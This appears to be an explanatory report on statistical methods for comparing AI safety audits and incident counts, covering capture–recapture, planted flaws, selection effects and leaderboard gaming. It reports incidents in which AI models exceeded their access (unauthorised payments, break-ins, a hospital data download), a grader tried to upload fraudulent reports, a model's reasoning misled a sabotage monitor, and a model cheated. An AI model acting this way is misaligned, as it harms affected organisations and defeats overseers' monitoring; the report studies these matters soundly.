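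OpenAI's count also reflects a low threshold for disclosure. In September it adopted a policy of reporting incidents "even when significance is uncertain", according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. It published six that day and introduced a new process for staff to report problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). By 16 October its disclosure page listed 19. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) notes that most dated from May or June and that OpenAI had found or disclosed them only months later. They include a payment that a model made from a cryptocurrency wallet its testers had not given it, and an automated grader's attempt to upload fraudulent reports. Anthropic's count of four would exclude both, because neither was a break-in at an outside organisation.

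The count also depends on the source. California's lawsuit, filed in November, alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Infobae adds that the company had made only 27 of these incidents public. OpenAI responded that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Comparing OpenAI's 80 with Anthropic's 4 can't settle that dispute, because OpenAI produced its count for an attorney general who was investigating it, and under a much broader definition.

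#### Runs, actions and empty records

Larger developers also run more tests. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cites unnamed sources who say that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of incidents, including failed attempts to get past restrictions. Most of the incidents are not known to have caused harm. Since the companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, even a low rate of misbehaviour can produce this many incidents. A model that misbehaves in 1% of runs will have 1,000 incidents in 100,000 runs and 10,000 in a million.

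Using the same test removes some of these differences, but the number of runs per model still matters. UK AISI put agents from Anthropic and OpenAI through the same fictional cyberattack, with internet access allowed. Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) reports 122 runs and 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The 19 actions occurred in 10 runs, so they weren't independent. If OpenAI's two actions came from separate runs, its model took unauthorised actions in two runs and Anthropic's did in eight. The published figures don't include the number of runs per model. With 61 runs each, the rates would be 13% for Anthropic's model and 3% for OpenAI's, but with 100 runs for Anthropic's and 22 for OpenAI's, they would be 8% and 9%.

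A company with no reported incidents may have safe models, or it may not have looked for incidents. The rules give it little reason to look. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains that the European Union's code for AI providers sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when the provider becomes aware of it. The deadline therefore never starts for a breach the provider doesn't discover.

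The value of a record with no flaws or incidents depends on how likely the search was to find a problem. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives two numerical examples. If a test finds harmful behaviour in 90% of risky models and 10% of acceptable ones, a clean result cuts the odds that a model is risky to a ninth of what they were. If the test finds it in 90% of risky models and 85% of acceptable ones, a clean result cuts the odds by only a third.

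By the same reasoning, finding one flaw can be evidence in a model's favour. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to either 1% or 0.5% of prompts, and a test of 520 prompts produces one harmful answer. The higher rate would produce about five on average, so the result favours the lower rate by nearly 7 to 1. We can interpret a count only if we know how many findings to expect from a search of that size.

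### Two teams and the flaws both missed

Ecologists and software testers have developed ways to estimate how much a search missed. Published uses of these methods in AI red teaming are hard to find, so the AI examples below are invented.

The simplest method, capture–recapture, needs two independent searches. Ecologists mark the animals they catch on one day and count how many of a later day's catch carry a mark. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a software version, in which one team looks for security flaws and leaves them unfixed, and a second team's search then shows how many of them are found again.

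In the deep audit, one team found 12 flaws in Model B and the other found 10. Six flaws were on both lists, which makes 16 distinct flaws. The first team therefore found 6 of the second team's 10. If it found all flaws at that 60% rate, its own 12 are 60% of the total, and the total is 20:

estimated total = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

So there are about four flaws that neither team found. Chance makes this estimate very imprecise, because an overlap of 6 is compatible, at the 95% level, with any total from 16 to about 40.

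The method assumes that the second team is no more likely to find a flaw the first team found than one it missed. Teams that use the same tools and try the same well-known attacks break this assumption, since they tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same difficult ones. The extra overlap between their lists makes the estimate too low. Suppose Model B has 50 flaws, 20 that common methods can reveal and 30 that they can't. If the first team finds 12 of those 20 and the second finds 10, they will have 6 in common on average. That overlap gives an estimate of 20 flaws, and the lists contain no evidence of the other 30.

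Teams that divide the work cause the opposite error. If one examines only cybersecurity and the other only medical advice, their lists will barely overlap and the estimate will be far too high. Auditors who plan to use capture–recapture should therefore give both teams the same scope but encourage them to use different methods.

The estimate also depends on how the auditors decide that two reports describe the same flaw. Matching reports is harder for an AI model than for a faulty line of code, because two differently worded prompts may exploit the same weakness or different ones. Matching five pairs of reports instead of six would have raised the estimate to 24 flaws, and matching seven would have lowered it to 17. False alarms inflate the estimate because they usually appear on only one list. If two of each team's unmatched findings were mistakes, removing them would shorten the lists to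 10 and 8 and lower the estimate to 13.

### Planting flaws to measure detection

The light audit had one team, so it had no second list to compare. Its organisers could instead have planted flaws without telling the team, much as software testers insert faults into a program and count how many the reviewers catch. For an AI model, the organisers could train a copy to misbehave in response to certain requests, then give that copy to the auditors.

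Suppose 20 flaws are planted in Model A and the team finds 5 of them, or 25%. If the team is equally good at finding real flaws, the 10 real flaws it found are also about 25% of the total, which would be about 40. But 20 planted flaws is a small sample, so the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 9% to 49%, and the total could be from roughly 20 to 115. That range doesn't account for luck in how many real flaws the team found.

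Model A now has an estimated 40 flaws and Model B an estimated 20, although the audits reported 10 and 16. The reversal is uncertain because the ranges overlap (20 to 115 for Model A and 16 to 40 for Model B). The two methods can also err in different ways, since the estimate for Model B leaves out flaws that neither team could have found, and the one for Model A depends on how closely the planted flaws resemble real ones. The auditors would get a fairer comparison by planting the same 20 flaws in both models.

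Organisers have to invent the flaws they plant, so they may choose types they already know how to find. The team would then find a larger share of the planted flaws than of the real ones, and the estimated total of real flaws would be too low.

Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts included a similar check, since the company already knew of four incidents and the search found all four. This is encouraging but not strong evidence, because a search with only a 47% chance of finding each incident would still find all four one time in 20, and Anthropic knew what those incidents looked like when it designed the search. Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. They caught all the incidents except the one that concerned the company most, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry. In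 that case, the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as a simulation. A detection rate measured on ordinary incidents may therefore overstate how often the worst ones are caught.

Planting many flaws can also change how well reviewers search. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), language models looked for security flaws in computer code. Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of the flaws in C files that contained one flaw each, but only 39%, or about 3.5 per file, in files that contained nine. The experiment concerned code, and human auditors may behave differently. Still, if an auditor is a language model that tends to stop after a few findings, planting 20 flaws could keep it from finding real ones.

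### Discovery curves

If auditors plot the number of distinct flaws they have found against the effort spent, the curve rises quickly at first and then flattens as they keep finding the same ones. Ecologists see the same curve when they survey the species in a forest.

Flaws that have turned up only once are the most useful here. If the auditors have seen almost every flaw many times, there are probably few left to find. If they have seen many only once, others have probably escaped by chance. I. J. Good, developing an idea of Alan Turing's, showed that the chance that the next observation will be something new is roughly

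number of things seen exactly once / total number of observations

The statistician Anne Chao later derived an estimate of how many species a survey has missed:

missed = (number seen once)² / (2 × number seen twice)

Suppose automated attacks in the deep audit produced 60 valid reports of Model B's 16 flaws. Six flaws appeared once, three appeared twice and the other seven appeared more often. The chance that the next report reveals a new flaw is about 6/60, or 10%. Chao's formula gives 6² / (2 × 3), or 6 missed flaws, for a total of 22. That total is a lower bound on average, because the counts barely reflect flaws that the attacks have almost no chance of triggering.

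In 2018 the computer scientist Marcel Böhme applied this reasoning to fuzzing, which means running a program on a very large number of automatically generated inputs to see whether any make it fail. He treated each input as an observation and each distinct behaviour of the program as a species. Testers can then estimate how likely further testing is to reveal a new behaviour, and use that estimate to decide when to stop.

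Automated attacks on AI models are similar enough to fuzzing for the comparison to be useful, if the software logs every success. The comparison works less well for human testers, who tend to move on once they have written up a flaw, so most flaws will appear only once however thorough the search was. Human testers also change tactics, and a new tactic can make a flattened curve rise again.

#### Comparing models at equal effort

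Discovery curves also let auditors compare two models without estimating how many flaws either has in total. Auditors read both curves at the same amount of effort, just as they can compare capability scores at the same token budget. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) applies part of this approach by fixing the number of queries and reporting how many distinct, validated flaws its method finds per unit of time. Experts also check a sample for false positives.

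Suppose the light audit's team worked for 300 hours, and one of the deep audit's two teams found 7 flaws in its first 300 hours and the other found 6. The light audit's 10 flaws then suggest that flaws are easier to find in Model A than in Model B. But the difference is small enough to be chance, and the light audit's team, whose expertise is unknown, may have been more skilled.

Even a large difference in the number of flaws found with equal effort would not show which model has more flaws in total. A model with 12 obvious flaws will look worse after 300 hours of testing than one with 50 obscure flaws, but the order may reverse after 3,000 hours. Comparing models at equal effort is still the right approach for someone who wants to know what an attacker with 300 hours would find.

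### Separating violations from detection

In 1990 the economist Jonathan Feinstein proposed detection-controlled estimation, a method for cases in which many inspectors of differing ability examine many subjects. For each inspection, the method treats the chance of a recorded violation as the chance of a violation times the chance of detecting it. Economists have used it on tax audits and on safety inspections of nuclear power plants.

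When an inspection records no violation, either the subject complied or the inspector missed a violation. The probability of this result is one minus the probability that the subject committed a violation and the inspector detected it. The analyst lets the chance of a violation depend on the subject's characteristics and the chance of detecting it depend on the inspector's, then finds the values that make the recorded violations and clean inspections most likely.

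One inspector's record isn't enough to estimate both the chance that a site has a violation and the chance that the inspector catches it. If an inspector records violations at 10% of sites, perhaps 10% have violations and the inspector catches them all, or perhaps half do and the inspector catches a fifth of them. Comparing inspectors helps. Suppose two evaluators each test many models from two developers and report how many have a certain kind of flaw.

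| Invented example | Developer X's models | Developer Y's models |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | 40% | 20% |
| Evaluator 2 | 20% | 10% |

Evaluator 1 reports the flaw twice as often as Evaluator 2 for both developers, so it is probably twice as good at finding the flaw. Both evaluators report the flaw twice as often in Developer X's models, so these probably have it twice as often. The true rates are still unknown, and could be 40% for Developer X and 20% for the other developer if Evaluator 1 misses nothing, or 80% and 40% if it misses half. Feinstein's method estimates the rates by assuming a particular mathematical form for how the chance of having the flaw and the chance of finding it each depend on their causes. If that form is wrong, the estimates may be wrong too. Planting flaws and counting how many Evaluator 1 finds would measure its detection rate without that assumption.

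The analyst also needs a variable that affects detection without affecting the chance of a violation, such as which evaluator happened to receive a model. If the best evaluators are assigned the models that already look most dangerous, their higher counts will reflect both their skill and the models they were given.

To use the method on AI, researchers would need results from several evaluators for each of many models, including audits that found nothing, along with each evaluator's hours, access and staff. They would also need a common definition of each kind of flaw, and they would have to remove false alarms first, because the basic method treats every recorded violation as genuine. Such data are scarce. Even benchmark scores, which are much easier to produce than audits, rarely come from more than one party. The method can't work on the two invented audits because each model had a different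 evaluator, which makes differences between the evaluators indistinguishable from differences between the models.

### Flaws of unequal severity

The calculations so far count every flaw equally, but some are far more serious than others, and many minor ones might never cause harm. OpenAI marked two of the four incidents it disclosed in mid-October as critical. Forlini reports that in one of them, a model got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital data. A reader would learn very little from a count of two that combined this incident with the grader's attempted fraudulent reports.

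Auditors can sort flaws into classes and either compare the counts in each class or weight the counts by class and add them up. Suppose the flaws in the invented audits divide as follows.

| Invented example | Critical | Serious | Minor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, light audit | 2 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Model B, deep audit | 1 | 3 | 12 | 16 |

With weights of 10, 3 and 1, Model A scores 32 and Model B scores 31. If the weight for a critical flaw is 5 instead of 10, Model A scores 22 and Model B scores 26. Whoever chooses the weights can therefore choose which model looks worse, so auditors should set the weights before they see the results and also publish the count for each class.

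Evaluators may also change their minds about severity. In July, Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told they had no internet access. After a fuller study, Anthropic concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness, and that it had been wrong to rely so heavily on the models' stated beliefs. Two audits with comparable counts can differ in how long the evaluators spent judging what each flaw meant.

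Sorting by severity also makes the estimates of missed flaws less certain. Serious and minor flaws may not be equally easy to find, so auditors need a separate detection rate for each class. Suppose 5 of the 20 flaws planted in Model A were critical and the light audit's team found 2 of them. The 95% interval for its detection rate on critical flaws would run from 5% to 85%, and the 2 real critical flaws it found would imply a total from 2 to 38. With numbers this small, a reader interested mainly in critical flaws will learn more from a detailed description of the three the auditors found than from any estimate of the total.

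## Selection effects in which models are tested and which results are published

A selection effect is a distortion caused by readers seeing an unfair sample of models, tests or results. Before a result is published, people choose which model to test, who tests it, which tests to run, which version to use, which results to publish and which flaws to fix first. Each choice tends to bias the published record in a particular direction, and often leaves some sign of the bias.

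| Choice | Usual effect | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Which models get a deep test | Audited models look worse than the rest, and the typical risk looks higher than it is | An earlier warning as the reason for the audit, or no stated reason |
| Which evaluators get access, and on what terms | The model looks safer, because rushed or dependent testers find or report less | Much less time than the evaluators needed; a developer that chooses, pays or approves |
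| Which tests they run | The model looks strong where the developer wants to advertise it, and untested risks go unnoticed | Tests that appeared in the last report but not in this one |
| Which version they test | The score is too high for the product people can use | A version name that customers can't find |
| Which results appear | The model looks better than it is | Planned tests without results; redactions |
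| Which flaws the developer fixes first | Repeating the same test understates the flaws that remain | Attacks that fail in their old wording but work in a new one |

### Who gets tested, and by whom

Auditors can't test every model deeply, so they have reason to concentrate on those that already look dangerous. Lawmakers are starting to require a similar focus. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes an Illinois law that from 2028 will require annual outside audits of large developers of the most advanced models. Under a federal bill, licensed evaluators would assess such developers every six months. This focus is a sensible use of scarce auditors, but it makes audited models a poor guide to the others. If half of the audited models have a dangerous flaw, the share among all models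 is probably lower.

Choosing a model because it looks dangerous doesn't have to distort its result if the auditors use only new tests. Suppose a quick screen makes Model B look dangerous, partly by bad luck, and this prompts the deep audit. If the auditors add the screen's results to their own, that bad luck stays in the published figure.

For unreleased models, the developer usually chooses the evaluators. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and reports that 68% were internal. That leaves an average of about two outside evaluations per card. The same outside organisations recur across developers, and some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate.

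The developer also sets the terms. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI to evaluate GPT-6 Astra in five business days before its release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and ended up with four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

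Evaluators who depend on developers may also hesitate to upset them. METR disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with those companies. Apart from the free products, it takes no payment from AI companies, and it controls its own research methods. Such ties don't prove that an evaluator is biased, and METR did publish unflattering findings about cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol.

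Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* explains that researchers who test models without an invitation risk losing their accounts or facing legal action, because leading companies' terms of service have prohibited jailbreaking even for safety research. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection.

The choice of tests can favour a model too. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluation systems grew out of efforts to market new models, including their results in coding and mathematics. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations don't measure how often models create security holes in software. Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for clients, so it benefits from demand for more testing. But when published results don't mention a risk, readers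 can easily assume that testers looked for it and found nothing.

Readers can find tests that a developer has dropped by comparing its report with the previous one. The developer may have a good reason for dropping a test, as OpenAI did when it found serious faults in SWE-bench Verified, but the report should include that reason.

### Publishing the best of several versions

Suppose a developer has 10 equally good versions of a model, tests each one and publishes only the highest score. If chance errors follow a normal distribution, the highest score is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true value. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the published score is about 3 points too high on average. The overestimate grows slowly with the number of versions, from 0.56 standard deviations for 2 versions to 2.25 for 50.

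In the invented example, Model A scored 30% and Model B 28% at the shared token budget. If Model A's 30% was the best of 10 such scores, each with 2 points of noise, a fairer estimate would be 27%, and Model B would be slightly ahead.

Chatbot Arena is a well-documented case of this problem. Users of this public leaderboard vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers to their prompt, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data on two million of these contests and found that some developers tested many private versions of a model before release. Meta had 27 on the site shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 between January and March 2025. Academic laboratories had none. Developers didn't have to publish the other versions or their scores.

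The researchers entered the same model twice to see how much chance could affect its score. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The researchers also simulated the gain from testing more versions, but the paper reports it inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

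The leaderboard's operators dispute the size of the effect. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* notes that the margins of error around the two scores for the same model overlap. LMArena puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to shrink as new votes come in. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the gain simulated by Singh and colleagues depends entirely on how much variation they assumed. The note also separates real differences between versions from luck, because a benchmark is meant to identify the best version and only the gain from luck is an error.

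LMArena is right that a 17-point gap could be chance, but a developer who publishes only the higher score benefits from that chance. A gain of 11 points is weak evidence of a model's quality, yet it could change the model's rank where four models fit within 17 points. LMArena's estimate is also consistent with the arithmetic above, because a gain of 11 points from publishing the best of 50 equally good versions implies noise of about 5 points per score (11 / 2.25), which is plausible for 3,000 votes.

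When versions do differ in quality, the best score combines quality and luck. If the standard deviation of quality is τ and that of the noise is σ, and both follow normal distributions, the share of the winner's apparent advantage that comes from luck is, on average,

σ² / (τ² + σ²)

When τ and σ are both 2 points, the best of 10 versions scores about 4.4 points above the average version, and half of that gap is luck.

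The version that scores highly may also differ from the one released to the public. Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in LMArena, where it ranked second. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that users soon noticed the public version lacked the experimental version's expressive, emoji-filled answers. LMArena said in a statement, reproduced on software developer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. New votes on the experimental version can correct for luck in its score, but they don't measure how well the public version performs.

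Private testing also gives developers more of the site's prompts, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 models with openly available weights shared 29.7%. When the researchers raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as the judge. Singh and colleagues cite the close correlation between ArenaHard's results and the leaderboard's (98.6%), but this doesn't establish that a model trained on this data would gain as much in human votes.

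#### What the leaderboard changed

In its reply, LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would mark the model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. The company is now called Arena, and its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, drops the threshold of 10. Arena now marks the score of any model that users tested anonymously before release as preliminary until enough new votes come in.

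Votes cast after the developer has chosen a version are a fair test of that version. But if the site pools them with the earlier votes, some of the bias remains. With 3,000 earlier votes and 2,000 new ones, about 60% of the original bias would still be in the score.

Developers can still test several versions, see the results privately and withdraw the versions they don't want. Willison criticised LMArena's response to the paper for avoiding this point, since hidden scores encourage developers to game the leaderboard and conceal how well their other models perform. A large share of the scores is hidden, as LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 pre-release tests alongside more than 400 public models.

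### Missing results and flaws already fixed

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said outside evaluators should have editorial independence. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites unnamed sources who say that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies wanted to protect trade secrets, but information about how a model works can also be information about its risks.

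Anthropic told Reuters that this account didn't describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but doesn't seek approval over whole reports, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки* ("Control instead of safety"), which relays Reuters' reporting, adds that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the report on the Hugging Face intrusion. The researchers said that their main conclusions stayed the same.

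Developers also fix flaws between testing and release, which makes the number of flaws in a report ambiguous. In the invented example, the deep audit found 16 of an estimated 20 flaws in Model B. Suppose the developer fixed 14 of them before release. The auditors could truthfully report 16 flaws found or 2 left unfixed, but the released model would still have about 6, so the published count could be well above or well below the number its users face. If the auditors repeated the same tests, they would find the 2 again and probably miss the other 4, because both teams missed those before.

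Some fixes block only the exact prompts that testers used. Testers can detect this by trying new prompts that exploit the same weakness. If the old prompts fail and the new ones work, the weakness remains even though the model now does better on the original test.

The public often can't tell whether a developer responded to a finding. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, covers 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026. It identified 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), it found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and attributed to the finding.

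Companies may have ignored fewer than 86% of the findings, because that definition counts a quiet fix as no response. The study also can't include findings that evaluators never published. Its main lesson for a reader comparing two models is that the public record seldom shows whether an old finding applies to the current version.

### When only flagged cases get a careful check

Selection can also happen inside a single evaluation. Suppose auditors want to know how many of a model's 1,000 transcripts contain cheating. An automated screen flags 100, and people read those and confirm 40. If nobody reads the other 900, the auditors will report 40 cases, and the screen will seem to have caught every one. Medical researchers call this verification bias, which arises when, for example, only patients with a positive screening test have a biopsy.

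The auditors can correct for this by reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts. Suppose they read 90 of the 900 and find 3 more cases. Each sampled transcript represents 10 unflagged ones, so the auditors can estimate that the screen missed about 30 cases. Adding the 40 it caught gives an estimated total of 70, which means the screen caught about 57% of cases.

The same reasoning works whenever cases had different but known chances of being checked. The auditors weight each confirmed case by one divided by its chance of being checked, then add up the weights. Flagged transcripts had a 100% chance and get a weight of 1, while unflagged ones had a 10% chance and get a weight of 10. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting.

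Chatbot Arena already uses a related form of weighting for AI models. Singh and colleagues found that it showed some models far more often than others. The most frequently shown models from Google and OpenAI each appeared in 34% of contests on their busiest days, but the one from Reka, a smaller company, peaked at only 3.3%. Arena says it reweights the votes so that such differences don't bias the scores.

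Weighting can also correct for the choice of which models get deep audits. In another invented case, 20 of 100 models look dangerous. Auditors test all 20 and find a certain flaw in 12. They also test a random 8 of the other 80 and find the flaw in 2. Of the 28 models they tested, 14 have the flaw, or 50%. Each of the 8 randomly chosen models represents 10 of the 80, so the weighted estimate for all 100 models is 12 + 2 × 10 = 32 with the flaw, or 32%.

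Auditors who compare two models need a separate sample for each, as they do for a judge's error rates. If they confirm 40 flagged cases for each model, but the screen catches 57% of cases for one and 80% for the other, the true totals are about 70 and 50.

#### Where weighting runs out

Large weights make an estimate imprecise. With 3 cases in a random sample of 90, the 95% interval for the number of cases among the 900 unflagged transcripts runs from about 7 to a little over 80. The screen may therefore have caught anywhere from a third to 85% of all cases.

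The method works especially badly when cases are rare. Anthropic's search for break-ins, for example, left about 472 million transcripts without a closer review. Suppose its staff had read a random million of those and found no incidents. By the rule of three, there could still be up to 3 incidents per million, or about 1,400 in total. They would learn more by sampling most heavily from the transcripts that came closest to being flagged, and recording the sampling rates so that they could weight the results.

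Weighting also works only if every model has some chance of being tested. If auditors never test models that look harmless, they have no results from those models to weight.

### When the reason for selection is hidden

Weighting works when auditors know each case's chance of selection. The problem is harder when a developer withholds results because they look bad, since the chance that a result is published then depends on the result itself. Economists deal with this in two main ways. Neither is standard in AI evaluation yet, so the examples here are invented.

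In the 1970s, James Heckman developed a method for problems such as estimating the wages that women could earn when only those with jobs had a recorded wage. Women who could expect only low pay were less likely to take a job, so the recorded wages were not a fair sample. Heckman's method models the chance that a result appears together with the result itself. In its simplest form, with normally distributed results, it gives

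average of published results = average of all results + ρ × σ × λ

Here ρ is the correlation between the unseen influences on publication and the unseen influences on the result, and σ is the standard deviation of all the results, published or not. λ depends only on the share of results that are published, and is 0.64 when that share is 60%.

Suppose developers publish 60% of their attack success rates, the published average is 20% and σ is 10 points. If publication has nothing to do with the results, ρ is zero and the average of all results is also 20%. If high rates are less likely to be published and ρ is −0.5, the published average is 3.2 points too low, so the average of all results is 23.2%. If ρ is −0.9, it is 25.8%.

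It is hard to estimate ρ because nobody sees the missing results. An analyst can infer it from the shape of the published results, but the estimate then depends on assuming that all the results, published and unpublished, would follow a normal distribution. A better approach is to find something that affects whether a result is published without affecting the result itself. An evaluator's contractual right to publish might work, if some evaluators always insist on it and others never do. But if developers grant that right mainly when they expect good results, the estimate will be wrong, and the error may not be visible in the data.

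Charles Manski proposed starting with what the data establish without such assumptions. The analyst first supposes that every missing result is as good as possible, then that every one is as bad as possible. If results appear for a share s of models and a fraction r of those have a flaw, the fraction among all models is between

s × r and s × r + (1 − s)

The width of this range is simply the share of results that are missing.

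Suppose auditors have tested 20 of 50 models and found a flaw in 12. The share of all 50 models with the flaw could be anywhere from 24% (12/50), if none of the other 30 has it, to 84% (42/50), if they all do. The analyst can narrow this range with a stated assumption that readers can judge. For example, if the auditors chose the 20 models because they looked dangerous, the others are probably no worse on average. At most 60% of the others (the rate among the tested models) would then have the flaw, and the range for all 50 would shrink to between 24% and 60%.

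The same method shows that a few missing results can leave a ranking open. At 10 attempts per request, before correcting for the judge's mistakes, the invented audits gave an attack success rate of 20% for Model A and 24% for Model B. Nobody knows who decided what to publish about Model A. Suppose its 20% came from 18 successes on 90 requests, and the developer had withheld the results for 10 more. Model A's rate on all 100 would be between 18% and 28%. Model B's 24% lies inside that range, so the 10 missing results alone would make it impossible to tell which model has the higher rate.

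These bounds work for percentages because a percentage can't go below zero or above 100. A count of flaws has no upper limit, so missing results leave only a lower bound.

### What a report has to disclose

Each correction requires different information. Worst-case bounds require only the number of planned or completed tests whose results are missing. Weighting requires the rule used to select cases for a careful check and each group's chance of selection. Correcting for the choice of the best version requires the number of versions tested and preferably all their scores. A selection model requires the most information, including the features of the unpublished tests and a factor that influenced publication but is unrelated to the results.

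Reports should explain why the auditors chose the model and who chose the auditors. They should state how much time the auditors requested, how much they received, and who could edit the report or block its publication. For each flaw, they should name the model version in which the auditors found it and state whether the developer fixed it before release and whether anyone retested it with new prompts.

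Evaluators can already supply some of this information. AEF-1 includes questions about testing conditions and conflicts of interest, and the public learned through it that SecureBio had four days. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that evaluators' proposed minimum conditions also cover recusal and pay that depends on factors such as the outcome. Developers and leaderboard operators hold other details, such as the number of private versions and their scores. Preregistration and independent publication would make these details harder to leave out.

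Readers can roughly correct for a report's withheld bad results if the report includes the number of missing results. Suppose a report gives results for 8 tests, and the model passed them all. The pass rate is 100% if the developer ran only those 8 tests, but it could be as low as 40% if the developer ran 20.

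## Lead-time effects when one evaluator detects a problem earlier

A more thorough audit tends to find more problems and to find them earlier. Earlier discovery distorts any figure that measures time from discovery, an effect that cancer researchers call lead-time bias.

Lead time is the interval between the day a screening test finds a cancer and the day symptoms would have led to a diagnosis. Suppose a patient will die of cancer at 70 regardless of treatment. The patient survives for three years after diagnosis if symptoms reveal the cancer at 67, but six if screening finds it at 64. *Estimating the Benefits of Oral Cancer Screening* gives a similar example, also with a three-year lead. If every patient were like this one, screening would raise five-year survival from 0% to 100%, even though no one would live longer.

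*Deceptive measures of progress in the NHS long-term plan for cancer* (Oke, Brown and colleagues, 2023) criticises the English health service's target of having 55,000 more people a year survive for at least five years after a cancer diagnosis. Because screening will always "start the clock earlier", survival times will rise whether or not treatment improves. Even if early treatment does delay death, the survival figures exaggerate the delay.

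### Slow cancers, harmless cancers and reclassified patients

A single screening test can find only cancers that are detectable that day and haven't yet caused symptoms. *The screening mammography paradox* explains that a tumour's chance of being found is proportional to how long it stays in this state. A tumour that does so for four years is four times as likely to be there on the day of the test as one that does so for one year. Slow-growing tumours also tend to be less deadly, so patients whose cancers were found by screening do better as a group even if early treatment achieves nothing, an effect called length bias.

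In the extreme case, called overdiagnosis, the cancer grows so slowly that the patient would have died of something else without noticing it. Such patients add to the number of survivors without changing the number of deaths. Oke and colleagues point to breast screening in the United States, where the share of breast cancers found at an early stage rose from 55% to 75% while the incidence of late-stage cancer stayed about the same. For every 45 late-stage cancers, doctors went from finding 55 early ones to finding 135.

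Better tests can also raise average survival by moving patients between groups. Suppose three patients with early-stage cancer survive 10, 8 and 3 years, an average of 7, and two with late-stage cancer survive 2 years and 1 year, an average of 1.5. A new scan shows that the 3-year survivor's cancer had already spread. Doctors move that patient to the late-stage group, and the averages rise to 9 and 2, although all five patients live as long as before.

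Statisticians call this the Will Rogers phenomenon, after a joke attributed to the American comedian. According to *Causes of Misleading Statistics and Research Results Irreproducibility* (2020), the first documented case concerned lung cancer. The physician Alvan Feinstein (not the economist behind detection-controlled estimation) showed that reported gains in survival came partly from new technology that revealed tiny secondary tumours.

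### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

South Korea's thyroid screening is a well-documented case of overdiagnosis. Clinics increasingly added a thyroid ultrasound to other cancer checks, and by 2011 the rate of new thyroid cancers was 15 times that of 1993, according to *Nationwide cohort study on the epidemiology and survival outcomes of thyroid cancer*. In *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2020) used adults' national insurance records to track this rise and the later fall.

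| Year | New cases | New cases per 100,000 | Patients with complications after surgery | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 15,943 | 46.6 | 3,043 | 322 |
| 2012 | 44,174 | 115.0 | 6,937 | 358 |
| 2015 | 25,165 | 63.5 | 4,294 | 331 |

New cases of thyroid cancer nearly tripled in six years, while deaths stayed between 300 and 400 a year. Almost everyone diagnosed survived for at least five years, and a medical-tourism website advertised "the highest thyroid cancer survival rate in the world". About 93% of patients had surgery, which has lasting effects. *What overdiagnosis looks like* (Lumley, 2014) quotes an analysis of more than 15,000 Korean patients in which 11% had underactive parathyroid glands after surgery and 2% had paralysed vocal cords.

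Kang and colleagues also compared income groups. In 2012, the richest fifth of Koreans had 148 new cases per 100,000 and the poorest fifth had 85, but the richest had a slightly lower death rate. We would expect this if richer people had more scans rather than more disease. For lung cancer and stroke, which are harder to overdiagnose, richer people had fewer cases and fewer deaths.

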